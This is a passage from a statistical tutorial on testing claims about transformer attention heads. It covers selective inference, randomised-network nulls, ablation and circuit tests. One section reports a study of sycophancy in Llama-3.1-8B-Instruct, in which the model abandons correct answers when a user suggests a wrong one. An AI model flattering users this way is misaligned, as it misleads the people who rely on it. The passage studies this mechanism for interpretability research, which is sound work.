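A small selective p-value means that the highlighted pixels probably differ in average brightness from the rest of the image. It doesn't show what any one head does, because the attention map combines all heads. It also doesn't show that the model's classification depends on the region. A region with a distinctive texture could be important to the classification but have the same average brightness as the rest of the image. Shiraishi and colleagues note, however, that a researcher could filter the image to test other properties.

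The null hypothesis, that the true average brightness is the same inside and outside the region, can be false even when there is no tumour. Healthy brain tissue varies in brightness, so the two averages will rarely be equal. If the model attends to a bright but healthy structure, the selective p-value can correctly be small. The value of 0.801 means that the scan provided little evidence of a difference after allowing for the selection.

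*si4onnx* (Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2025) presents software that allows more suitable comparisons. It can compare a highlighted region with its surroundings or with the same region in a normal reference image. It only works for networks built from linear pieces, so it doesn't cover ordinary attention layers.

Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, test tissue slides that a model has divided into patches, each with an attention score. For each high-scoring patch, they find the most similar patches of normal tissue and use the most central one as the reference. Their p-value accounts for how both patches were chosen. Testing whether a patch differs from normal tissue that resembles it is closer to what a pathologist would ask. A significant difference could still come from staining or another artefact.

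Other researchers have applied the same approach beyond images. In *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference*, Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025) tested the sensors and moments that a network highlighted in recordings of brain waves. They stress that their error rate holds however badly the network was trained. A significant result is therefore no evidence that the network learned anything sensible. In their simulations, Bonferroni was so strict that it produced almost no false positives, and *Quantifying Statistical Significance of Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection via Selective Inference* (2025) reports the same for a test of unusual data points.

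### The best head on the prompts that selected it

Nishino and colleagues had to use the same data twice because a saliency map explains a single input. A researcher who studies attention heads usually wants to know about many prompts, and can write new ones instead of reusing the same data. This helps because words have no obvious equivalent of pixel noise.

The scan of GPT-2 small's 144 heads shows why new prompts are necessary. Suppose each head's difference between test and control prompts varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1.76 points, as in the earlier example, and the heads vary independently. With eight prompts, the standard error is *s* = 0.62. The largest of 144 independent standard normal values is 2.63 on average. Even if no head responds to repetition, the head with the largest difference will show about 2.63*s* = 1.64 points, and its difference on new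 prompts will be zero on average.

If some heads do respond, the best head is partly good and partly lucky. Let the true effects follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation τ. On average, the best head's difference is then

2.63 × √(τ² + s²)

on the prompts that selected it, and τ²/(τ² + s²) times as much on new ones. The table gives both values in percentage points:

| Prompts used to select the head | No true effects: same prompts / new prompts | True effects with τ = 0.6: same prompts / new prompts |
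|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.64 / 0 | 2.28 / 1.10 |
| 32 | 0.82 / 0 | 1.78 / 1.40 |
| 128 | 0.41 / 0 | 1.63 / 1.53 |

With eight prompts, the selected head loses half of its apparent effect. With 128, it loses only about 6%.

Confidence intervals for the best head also miss the true value too often. If no head responds, the true value is zero, and the usual 95% interval contains it only when the best of the 144 means is less than 1.96 standard errors above zero. This happens in 0.975¹⁴⁴, or 2.6%, of cases. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, found a similar failure in simulations of "inference on a winner". Their 90% intervals for the winner contained the true value 0.85% of the time when there were no real effects, and 88.8% of the time when effects were strong, because the truly best candidate then nearly always won.

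They also show that correcting for the number of candidates is less reliable when the wrong candidate wins. In a simulation with one real effect, Bonferroni-corrected 90% intervals contained the winner's true value 98.3% of the time overall, but only 81.1% of the time when the wrong candidate won. So a researcher who picks the wrong head is also more likely to misjudge the size of its effect. Neufeld and colleagues prefer methods that are reliable whichever candidate wins, such as testing on separate data.

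By the definition of double dipping quoted above, reusing data biases a test only when the test statistic depends on the selection criterion under the null hypothesis. Suppose the researcher picks the head whose attention changes most between test and control prompts, ignoring the direction of each change. If repetition affects no head, reversing the signs of the changes doesn't alter their sizes, so the same head is selected. All 256 sign patterns remain equally likely, and the sign-flip test is still valid. However, this selection rule favours noisy heads.

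When no new prompts are available, one option is to choose hypotheses from p-values with added randomness and then test them without the original data, as *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026) describes. How much randomness to add is still an open question.

### New prompts need new templates

A simple remedy, as in the two-stage scan described earlier, is to test the pattern on a second set of prompts. *Brain networks underlying the processing of sound symbolism related to softness perception* reports doing this with brain scans, using one dataset to locate the points of peak activity and another to measure activity at those points. For attention heads, the first set of prompts can be used to make every remaining choice, including the head, the query position, the target set and the measure. Both the p-value and the estimate should come from the second set alone, because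 averaging two sets of eight prompts would leave half of the inflation in the estimate.

A researcher can also select the best head separately on each set. If no head responds and all are equally noisy, the same head will come first in both sets only one time in 144.

Shared templates undo this protection. Suppose that no head responds to repetition in general, but each has a quirk in how it reacts to the wording "Then [name] met [name] and [name] left". Let the quirks have a standard deviation of 1 point across heads, in addition to the variation between prompts. The average results for the best of 144 heads are then:

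| Measured on | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The eight prompts that selected the head | 3.10 |
| Eight new prompts from the same template | 2.24 |
| New prompts from other templates | 0 |

A difference of 2.24 on the second set of eight prompts is 3.6 standard errors above zero and would usually pass a sign-flip test, even though the head has no general preference for repeated names. The researcher should therefore divide the templates between the two sets, not the individual prompts. Passages cut from one document should likewise stay in the same set.

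Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, deals with the same problem in a study of how a code model's neurons respond to elements of Python such as the "for" loop. Wilam generates two sets of prompts with the same core pieces of code but different surrounding code. The disagreement between the two sets therefore measures only the noise from the surrounding code, so Wilam resamples the cores to estimate the rest of the uncertainty.

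### One neuron, three apparent meanings

New templates may still be too similar if they all come from one kind of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from one set of Wikipedia passages began with the date of an event, and those from a collection of novels described people taking things out of pockets and cases.

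If the researchers had found the song pattern in one half of the Quora dataset's 164,246 questions and checked it in the other half, it would probably have passed. They could see the mistake only by checking a different kind of text.

Neuron 221 was not unusual, as each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for individual neurons, 82% of those for random directions (arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons), and 14% of the sets of random sentences. A clear pattern among top sentences is therefore no evidence that a particular neuron has a meaning of its own.

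Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by how BERT arranges sentences in its vector space. Each dataset occupies its own region, and sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to resemble each other, but they differ from one dataset to another.

Some patterns held across datasets. For each neuron and each of 915 common tokens, the researchers checked whether the token became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. About 1.6% of pairs showed the same trend in all four datasets, far more than expected by chance. The most consistent tokens were mostly common words such as "can", "is" and "was", rather than words tied to a distinctive topic.

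Researchers can easily check attention heads the same way as neurons, by testing them on other kinds of text. If a head seems to favour repeated names in sentences from novels, the researcher can also test it on news reports and emails, and report the results separately.

### Writing the hypothesis down first

Testing on a second set of prompts only helps if the researcher makes every choice before seeing the results on that set. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* mentions an early study in which the researchers openly said they chose their time windows after inspecting the brain waves. More often, researchers spend months alternating between looking at the data and testing them, until they no longer know which came first.

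Even a few open choices can raise the chance of a false positive. Three possible target sets, two ways of handling the attention sink and two ways of averaging over positions make 12 possible analyses. If their results were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 0.05 level would be 46%. In practice the results would be correlated, so the chance would be lower, but it could still be well above 5%.

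A dated note that records the entries from the earlier table of choices, the test and its cut-off removes this freedom. Wilam also set in advance how large an effect must be to count. A neuron-level response to a Python element counts as concentrated only if it exceeds the value for an untrained network by more than three units of measured noise and meets a minimum for agreement between the two sets of prompts. Wilam chose which elements to include by applying a rule to the whole grammar of Python rather than judging each case.

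Researchers can still explore after writing down a hypothesis. Neufeld and colleagues quote the statistician John Tukey, who called it "an obvious mistake" to concentrate on confirmation and neglect exploration, since new ideas have to come from somewhere. If the second set of prompts suggests a better target set, the researcher can report the planned test and then test the new idea on a third set of prompts.

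## Comparing a trained model with randomised networks

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. They then tested each of the scan's 8,064 voxels (small cubes) for a change in signal while a photograph was shown. Sixteen voxels passed at a p-value cut-off of 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

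With that many tests, about eight voxels should pass by chance. The usual smoothing of the images also gives neighbouring voxels similar noise, so false positives tend to form clusters that look like active brain regions. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a lenient cut-off of 0.25. In the later journal article, Bennett and colleagues reported that 67 of 260 brain-scan studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had not corrected for the number of tests.

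*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, since revised) uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that finds an explanation in a system known to contain none. Correcting for multiple tests removed the false brain activity in the original scan of a dead salmon, but it doesn't help when a random network really does perform better than chance. For example, a network with random weights still gives "terrible" and "wonderful" different vectors, so a classifier can use them to learn to tell bad film reviews from good ones.

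### A p-value from random networks

The remedy is to run the whole analysis on *B* randomised networks as well as on the trained one, and compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1).

If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be another draw from the same pool as the random networks, so it would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 networks. Its chance of ranking in the top 5% would be at most 5%. The added 1 counts the trained network, as the sign-flip test counts the observed pattern of signs. If three of 100 random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04.

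The test is valid for any number of random networks, *B*, but *B* limits how small the p-value can be. The minimum is 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100. A Bonferroni correction for 12 layers would require a p-value of 0.0042 or less, which takes at least 239 random networks.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to probes, which are simple models trained to read some property from a network's internal vectors. Each of its three experiments uses 100 randomised networks.

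The sentiment probes used 1,000 sentences and predicted whether a film review was positive from BERT's average vector for the text. They did much better than guessing in every layer of the trained model. Their advantage over probes on fully reinitialised models grew in the later layers but was not significant in any layer.

The probes had to label the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences. Only the middle layers of trained BERT did significantly better than the random models. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the word's identity, which random layers also preserve.

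In one test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small language model Pythia-160m. The randomised models kept the trained token vectors but had random weights in every layer above them. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates (R² ≈ 0.45). Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, and the trained model's final layers did significantly better than that.

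The randomness in this test comes from the weights, whereas in the earlier tests on attention heads it came from the choice of prompts. Every network sees the same sentences, so a small p-value shows that training matters for the score on these sentences, but not that the result would hold on others. A random network tested against other random networks would still pass up to 5% of the time, so the paper's claim that no dead salmons can remain when the null networks are fully random is too strong.

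### The same test for an attention score

None of these experiments measured attention, but the same procedure works for an attention score such as the difference between test and control prompts:

1. Fix the prompts, the target set, the treatment of attention sinks and the score.
2. Compute the score for the trained head. If the head is to come from a scan, search all heads and record the highest score.
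3. Create *B* networks with the same architecture, drawing their weights from the distribution that the trained model started from.
4. Repeat step 2 in every network, including any search.
5. Compute the p-value from the formula above.

Head 0 in layer 3 of trained GPT-2 small shares only its position in the architecture with head 0 in layer 3 of a random network. If the researcher chose the trained head in advance, it can fairly be compared with one head from layer 3 of each random network. If it was chosen as the best of 144, it has to be compared with the best of 144 in each random network. Recording only the best head also takes much less computing, because 19 random networks are enough for a p-value of 0.05, while a Bonferroni correction for 144 separate heads would need 2,879.

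### Why an untrained head can favour repeated tokens

An untrained head has had no opportunity to learn anything about repetition, but it can still pass a test for it. Let *a* and *b* be the vectors of two words. In the first layer, and leaving position aside, the score between a query from *a* and a key from *b* is

s(a, b) = (W_Q a) · (W_K b) / √d,

where W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices and *d* is the number of entries in a query. In an untrained head both matrices are random, so the score between a word and its own copy, s(a, a), is as likely to be negative as positive. But once the weights are drawn, it is the same number in every prompt.

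The typical size of an attention score in a randomised network depends on how the weights are initialised. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, a common choice, and the word vectors have 768 entries with a variance of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of 768 × 0.02², or about 0.3.

Suppose that s("Anna", "Anna") happens to be 0.3 in some untrained head. A researcher tests this head with prompts that all repeat "Anna", and replaces the earlier copy with a different name in each control prompt. The scores for the other names vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, so the difference between test and control averages 0.3 and also has a standard deviation of 0.3. With *n* prompts, the t statistic is about

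0.3 / (0.3/√n) = √n.

The test statistic is 2.8 with eight prompts, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.01. With 100 prompts, the statistic rises to 10 and the p-value falls below 10⁻¹⁵, and adding more prompts shrinks it further.

The test is right about "Anna", because this head really does attend more from "Anna" to "Anna" than from "Anna" to other names. The mistake is to conclude that it favours repeated tokens. Tossing a coin to decide which of two names to repeat doesn't solve the problem if every prompt uses the same two names. The average effect of repetition for that pair,

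½ [s(a, a) − s(a, b) + s(b, b) − s(b, a)],

is also a fixed random number.

Varying the repeated word mostly solves this problem. Each word has its own random s(a, a), positive for some words and negative for others, so the preferences largely cancel out. The standard error also reflects the variation between words, which it couldn't when every prompt repeated "Anna".

A small bias specific to each head can remain, because the average of s(a, a) over all words is rarely exactly zero. We can estimate its size by combining the two matrices into one 768 × 768 matrix, M = W_Qᵀ W_K / √d. The score for one word is a sum over all 768² entries of M, each multiplied by two entries of the word's vector. If different entries of the word vectors are uncorrelated, averaging over many words removes every term except those on the diagonal of M. That leaves a sum of 768 random numbers instead of 768², so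 its standard deviation is smaller by a factor of √768, or about 28. The typical bias is therefore 0.3/28, or 0.011.

A bias this small has almost no effect on a test with a hundred prompts, but a large enough sample will detect it. The table gives the approximate share of untrained heads for which a two-sided test over prompts would be significant at the 0.05 level:

| Prompts | Same repeated word in every prompt | Different repeated word in every prompt |
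|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 13% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 47% |

Half of these heads would seem to favour repeated tokens and half to avoid them. The calculation is for the first layer, but copies of a word remain similar in later layers too, because those layers add to a token's vector rather than replacing it.

The bias depends on the architecture. If a model used one matrix for both queries and keys, s(a, a) would always be positive, because it would be the squared length of a vector divided by √d. With the weights above and 64 entries per query, it would average about 2.5, so every untrained head would give a copy roughly 12 times as much attention as an unrelated token. The random networks must therefore have the same architecture as the trained one.

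Randomised networks also give the head that favours "Anna" a more sensible p-value of about 0.16, instead of 10⁻¹⁵, because about 16% of untrained heads have a preference of 0.3 or more for any given word. If the researcher had picked that head from 144, its preference would be even less remarkable, since the largest preference among 144 untrained heads averages about 0.8 (2.63 × 0.3).

As in the maximum-statistic test, the choice of statistic matters, and a researcher who wants to know whether a preference is consistent should compare t statistics rather than mean differences. The example head from the eight-sentence test had a mean difference of 2.43 percentage points and a t statistic of 3.9. With six visible tokens, an untrained head's difference would vary between sentences with a standard deviation of about 6 points, so its mean over eight sentences would have a standard deviation of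 about 2.1 points. About 12% of untrained heads would therefore reach a mean of 2.43 points through noise alone, but only about 0.3% would reach a t statistic of 3.9.

### Shuffled attention in protein models

Randomised networks can also fail to produce any score. In *BERTology Meets Biology*, Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020) studied five transformers trained on proteins, where each token is one amino acid. They counted only attention weights above 0.3 and measured how many of these pointed to a particular kind of target, such as a specific amino acid. They planned two null models, one with random weights and one trained on shuffled sequences, but neither produced any weights above 0.3.

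The calculation above predicts this for a network with random weights. In a protein of 200 amino acids, an attention weight of 0.3 requires a score about 4.4 above the rest. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, that gap is about 15 standard deviations.

Vig and colleagues concluded that strong attention weights do not arise by chance, but that these null models could not show whether the weights were on the right tokens. So they made another null model by shuffling the trained model's attention weights. If a token's attention weights over a five-token sequence were 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0, the shuffled weights might be 0.2, 0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1.

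For each amino acid, they then found the head that attended to it most. These are four of the 20 results for a model with 144 heads, in percent:

| Amino acid | Share of all tokens | Top head, trained | Top head, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proline | 4.6 | 98.3 | 7.6 |
| Cysteine | 1.3 | 83.2 | 9.3 |
| Glutamic acid | 6.9 | 16.2 | 11.8 |
| Glutamine | 3.8 | 7.1 | 9.2 |

Vig and colleagues also tested the top head for each amino acid against that amino acid's share of all tokens, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of heads. All 20 results were significant, with p-values below 0.00001, including the one for glutamine, where the best head after shuffling scored higher than the best trained head. The test treats every strong weight as an independent observation, but many come from the same protein.

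Cysteine shows the same problem. Shuffling moves attention weights within each protein, so if a head's strong weights occur mainly in cysteine-rich proteins, they will still land on cysteine more often than average after shuffling. This would explain why the same head ranked first for cysteine before and after shuffling, and why its shuffled score was seven times cysteine's share of all tokens. The shuffled model is therefore a better baseline than the overall frequency. The scores for proline and cysteine are far above both baselines, the score for glutamic acid is only modestly above the shuffled baseline, and the score for glutamine gives no sign of a specialised head.

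In another comparison, the researchers measured how similarly the heads attend to each pair of amino acids. These similarities had a correlation of 0.73 with a standard table of how easily one amino acid can replace another in a protein, and −0.02 after shuffling. The difference is large, but they report only one shuffled version of each model, and with B = 1 the smallest possible p-value is 1/2. More shuffles would have taken little compute, since they don't require running the model again.

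### Choosing a comparison

Each possible null keeps some properties of the trained model and removes others:

| Null | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform attention | The number of visible tokens | Does the target get more than an equal share? |
| Shuffled weights | The sizes of each position's weights | Do the large weights fall on the target? |
| Shuffled tokens | The model and the words in the prompt | Does the pattern depend on word order? |
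| Gaussian noise | Only what the researcher builds in | Does the score differ from random numbers? |
| Reinitialised blocks | The token vectors and any layers left alone | Does the pattern depend on training in the replaced layers? |
| Full reinitialisation | The architecture and the tokens | Does the pattern depend on training at all? |
| Early checkpoint | Everything learned up to that point | Did the pattern appear later in training? |

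Averaged over all possible shuffles of the attention weights, the target's share is the same as under uniform attention. Shuffling also shows how much that share varies by chance, but attention sinks distort both comparisons in the same way. If a head gives 0.80 to the first token and 0.04 to each of five others, one of which is an earlier copy, shuffling raises the copy's average weight to 0.17. The head then seems to avoid the copy, although it treats all five tokens alike. The researcher should remove the sink before shuffling, as Vig and colleagues did with BERT's special tokens.

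Shuffled tokens are a poor null for the duplicate-token score. A sentence with two copies of "Anna" still has two copies after shuffling, so a head that matches identical tokens may score just as high. The researcher has to replace one copy, as in a control prompt, to remove the repetition. Shuffling works better for the induction score because it breaks up the repeated phrases.

A test against Gaussian noise is easy to pass. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) traced paths through small OLMo-2 models from the end of an instruction to the answer, and recorded how often each head lay on an important path. They then used a t-test over 100 prompts to compare each head's activity with Gaussian noise. Most heads differed significantly, and most of the others were either always or never active.

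If the noise had a mean of zero, a head active in only 5 of 100 prompts would have a t statistic of 2.3 and pass the test. Activity rates can't be negative, so any head that is occasionally active will differ from such noise, whatever the reason for its activity. Bigoulaeva and colleagues learn more from comparing the same heads across instructions, which showed that the active heads were similar in the early layers and differed in the later ones.

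Reinitialising only some layers can separate what those layers learned from what was already in the token vectors, as in the experiment on place names. But trained word vectors often vary mainly along a few directions, which makes a random head's preferences for different words cancel less completely. If the vectors effectively varied along 50 directions, a random head's typical bias would be 1/√50, or 14%, of its preference for a single word, compared with 4% for 768 directions.

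Early checkpoints resemble the trained model more than random networks do. They may already attend to nearby tokens or to a sink, in which case these patterns can't explain a difference from the final model. However, few developers publish early checkpoints, and each training run provides only one network at a given stage. Even with the nine public seeds of a Pythia model, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/10.

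### Is a random network too easy to beat?

A researcher might object that we learn little by rejecting the hypothesis that a trained model behaves like a random one, because nobody believes it. The objection is especially strong for attention heads because training makes weights larger and attention sharper. A trained head can therefore have a score of 3 for a word and its copy where an untrained head has 0.3, even if the trained head learned nothing about repetition. In the protein models, any preference among strong weights would have exceeded the result from random networks that had no strong weights.

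*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* agrees that outperforming a randomised network is "a low bar", although the sentiment probes did not clear it. It recommends using more specific nulls and reporting which was chosen. Several need no more compute than running the model once, including random rotations of the vectors in the layer under study.

Rotations preserve the vectors' lengths, which avoids the objection about scale. But to test a claim about repetition, the researcher must rotate only the vectors used to compute the keys. If the queries and keys both come from rotated vectors, two copies of a word still have identical vectors. A head that scores words by the dot product of their vectors would then favour copies exactly as before, so the null would reproduce the effect being tested.

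Even a good null leaves open which explanation is correct. The paper argues that researchers should treat an explanation as an estimate, with a stated target and a measure of uncertainty, and check whether other explanations fit the data equally well. For example, testing against more random networks could not distinguish a head that compares tokens from one that tracks the characters already in the story, since both could attend from the second "Anna" to the first. A prompt that first calls Anna "the girl" might distinguish them, because only the head that tracks characters should attend from "Anna" to "girl".

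## Whether a head with a significant pattern affects the model's output

Head 0 in layer 3 could pass every test so far and still have no effect on GPT-2 small's predictions. Attention weights show which positions a head takes information from, but its output also depends on the value vectors at those positions and on a matrix that turns their weighted sum into an update to the current token's vector. Later layers may not use that update.

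A head's attention pattern doesn't affect its output when the tokens it attends to all have the same value vector. If the first "Anna" and "met" both had the value vector (1, 2), a head would produce (1, 2) whether it split its attention between them 90/10 or 10/90. To find out whether a head matters, researchers have to change it and see whether the model's predictions change.

### The 2019 debate about attention as explanation

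Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace, in *Attention Is Not Explanation* (2019), argued that attention weights often fail to show which words a prediction depends on. They studied recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, with a single attention layer on top. They compared each word's attention weight with two other measures of its importance: how sensitive the prediction was to the word's vector, and how much the prediction changed when the word was removed. Attention weights usually agreed only weakly with these measures. Jain and Wallace then kept the trained network fixed and, searching one text at a time, often found very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged.

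Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention Is Not Not Explanation* (2019) that no trained network had produced these alternative weights. When they replaced the learned weights with uniform ones, the network did about as well on some tasks, so those tasks can't show whether attention explains anything. They then trained whole networks to make the same predictions as the originals while attending as differently as possible, and gave both sets of weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately. This model did better with the original weights, so those weights did contain information about which words matter.

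Both results can be true, because learned weights can be informative about a task even if other weights would lead to the same prediction. But neither experiment shows what one head among hundreds contributes in a transformer, where later layers process its output.

### Three ways to remove a head

Ablation replaces a head's output and measures the change in the model's predictions. The result depends on the replacement. Suppose that a head adds 6 to the model's score for the right next token in a test prompt, 5 on average over many prompts, and 2 in the control prompt (invented numbers). If later layers simply pass on these contributions, the three common methods give:

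| Replacement | Change in score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation: a vector of zeros | −6 | The head's whole contribution |
| Mean ablation: the head's average output | −1 | What it adds beyond its usual output |
| Resampling: its output on another prompt, here the control | −4 | What it passes on about the difference between the prompts |

Zero ablation can exaggerate a head's importance, because later layers may rely on the constant part of its output. Mean ablation keeps that part. Resampling, also called activation patching, keeps everything the two prompts have in common, so it is the closest match to a test with control prompts.

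Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses resampling to test a complete explanation of a head. If the explanation implies that two inputs are equivalent for some part of the model, swapping that part's activity between them should not worsen the predictions. In a test on induction heads in a two-layer model, scrubbing based on a simple exact-match explanation preserved only part of the model's performance, and more detailed versions preserved more. The idealised attention patterns that Scherlis tested gave a similar result.

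### Random heads as a control

Removing many heads tends to damage a model whichever heads they are. The control is to remove the same number of random heads, preferably from the same layers, because models may depend more on some layers than on others. If the tested set has two heads in layer 5 and one in layer 6, each random set should also have two in layer 5 and one in layer 6. The researcher then calculates the p-value as with randomised networks, by counting the random sets that do at least as much damage as the tested set.

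Random heads may still be too weak a control, because many heads attend mostly to the start token and probably add little to the residual stream on most prompts. A stricter control would use random heads whose outputs are about as large as those of the tested heads.

### Induction heads and learning from examples

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, such as three pairs of opposites followed by a new word. Researchers have credited this ability, called in-context learning, to induction heads and to function-vector heads, whose output represents the task. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares the two kinds in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

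They scored heads for induction by their attention on repeated random tokens, and function-vector heads by their effect on the model's output. For each task, they averaged a head's output over prompts with correct examples. They then inserted this average into prompts with shuffled example answers and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They scored the heads on 26 tasks and tested the effect of ablating heads on 19 other tasks, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples in each prompt.

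In seven models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction and function-vector scores. In the other five, the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the scores were related, since the top function-vector heads in most models were at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

The overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads affected the ablation results. When Yin and Steinhardt mean-ablated up to 20% of heads, ablating those with high induction scores hurt accuracy more than ablating random heads. But in models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads did about as little harm as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top 2% of induction heads still caused a large drop in accuracy. Induction heads generally sit in slightly earlier layers than function-vector heads, so Yin and Steinhardt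 also ablated random heads concentrated in particular layers.

The comparison somewhat favors the function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for raising the probability of correct answers, which is close to what the ablation measures. They chose the induction heads only for where they attend, then left the ones with the largest known effect on answers out of the ablation. It would be surprising if the function-vector heads didn't matter more. The more informative finding is that, in the larger models, strong induction attention alone did not predict more damage than a random choice of heads.

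The effect of removing a head also depends on the outcome measure. Olsson and colleagues had measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Removing induction heads had a larger effect on that measure than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew.

### Induction heads and recalling the next word

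For a task closer to what induction heads do, the attention pattern is a better guide. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, gave models 500 common words in random order and then repeated the word in the middle. They measured the probability of the word that had followed it the first time, averaged over 5,000 random orders. These are the results for the instruction-tuned models after removing the heads with the highest induction scores:

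| Model | 1 head removed | 100 heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.30% | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.417% | 0.018% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.354% | 0.157% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.065% | 0.060% |

Llama hardly showed the behaviour even before any heads were removed, since picking one of the 500 words at random would already give each a probability of 0.2%. In the other three models, the probability fell by 56% to 96%. Removing the same number of random heads usually raised the probability, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation for the fall.

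Bajaj and colleagues drew the random heads from outside the top 300 by induction score, matching the number of heads but not the layers. Gemma 2 9B has only 672 heads, so removing 300 random heads means removing 81% of the 372 outside the top 300. They also tested whether models could reproduce a list of 14 letters after seeing examples of the task. Only Llama and Qwen learned to do this reliably, and removing induction heads reduced their performance more than removing random heads did.

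The induction scores for the instruction-tuned Mistral model are puzzling because they average 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.08. Under the printed formula, nearly every head would have to give about half its attention to the induction target, whereas uniform attention would give it less than 0.1%. A score like TransformerLens's abs score could produce such values, since it can assign 0.50 to a head that attends only to the first token. If such a score was used, the 100 "induction heads" may include some that mostly attend to the first token.

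### Heads that carry a user's opinion

Researchers can also start from a head's effect and examine its attention afterwards. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied questions that a model answers correctly until the user suggests a wrong answer. They ran each question through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without the user's opinion. Then, for one head at a time, they copied the head's output at the last token from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and measured how far this restored the correct answer.

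A second comparison used prompts without a user opinion and swapped the letters of two answer options. Heads from layer 17 on that had a large effect in one comparison also tended to have one in the other (a correlation of 0.85), so they probably retrieve answers in general. In earlier layers the correlation was 0.26, and a few heads, which Chen and colleagues call opinion heads, had a large effect only when the user had stated an opinion. Replacing the outputs of the top four opinion heads reduced the share of answers that followed the user's wrong opinion from 100% to 13.5%. Zero-ablating a single head raised accuracy on prompts with a wrong opinion by up to 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy on prompts without an opinion by at most 6.

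The starting point is 100% because the researchers kept only questions on which the opinion changed the model's answer, so any disturbance could only lower that share. Ordinary accuracy fell only slightly, which shows that ablation did not simply break the model, but removing random early heads would show how easily any disturbance restores the correct answer.

Opinion heads might just be induction heads that copy the letter the user named. To check this, Chen and colleagues measured each head's attention and copying separately on repeated random tokens. For copying, they compared the head's direct contribution to the correct next token's score with its contributions to the scores of 512 random tokens. They counted a head as an induction head if it was above the 95th percentile on both measures. Seven of the model's 1,024 heads met this criterion, and none of them were among the top ten opinion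 heads.

That last result is weak evidence, because ten heads picked at random would also include none of the seven about 93% of the time. All ten opinion heads also had copying scores near zero, which is more informative. In another test, the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, for example "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen. Eight of the ten heads with the largest effects were the same as before, although there was no shared word to copy. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", the overlap fell to four of ten, so a head's importance can depend on how the user expresses disagreement.

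### When another head takes over

A head can matter even if removing it doesn't change the model's output. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small, which contribute little to naming the right person until a researcher removes the heads that normally do it. Testing heads one at a time would underestimate the importance of both groups.

Removing two groups separately and together can reveal this. Suppose that the accuracies are as follows (invented numbers):

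| | Function-vector heads intact | Function-vector heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads intact | 60% | 40% |
| Induction heads removed | 58% | 20% |

Removing the induction heads lowers performance by 2 points if the function-vector heads are intact and by 20 points if they are not. Yin and Steinhardt's main comparison spared the top function-vector heads, so it mostly corresponds to the left column. It shows that larger models can lose many of their induction heads with little effect on performance, but those heads may still contribute when other mechanisms fail.

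GPT-2 small has 10,296 possible pairs of heads, and too many larger groups for a researcher to test them all. If an equivalence test shows that removing a head has little effect, the conclusion holds only when the other heads are intact.

### Testing a whole circuit

A circuit is a set of heads and other components, with the connections between them, that supposedly performs a task. Testing the whole circuit can avoid some of the problems of removing one head at a time. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three strict tests:

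- **Equivalence:** on a random input, the circuit alone should be about as likely to outperform the full model as the reverse. The null hypothesis is that the circuit does better on 40% to 60% of inputs.
- **Independence:** without the circuit, the model's performance on each input should be unrelated to the full model's performance. A permutation test checks for any remaining relationship.
- **Minimality:** every connection should matter. The test compares the effect of removing each one with the effect of removing connections from random paths added to the circuit, and applies a Bonferroni correction.

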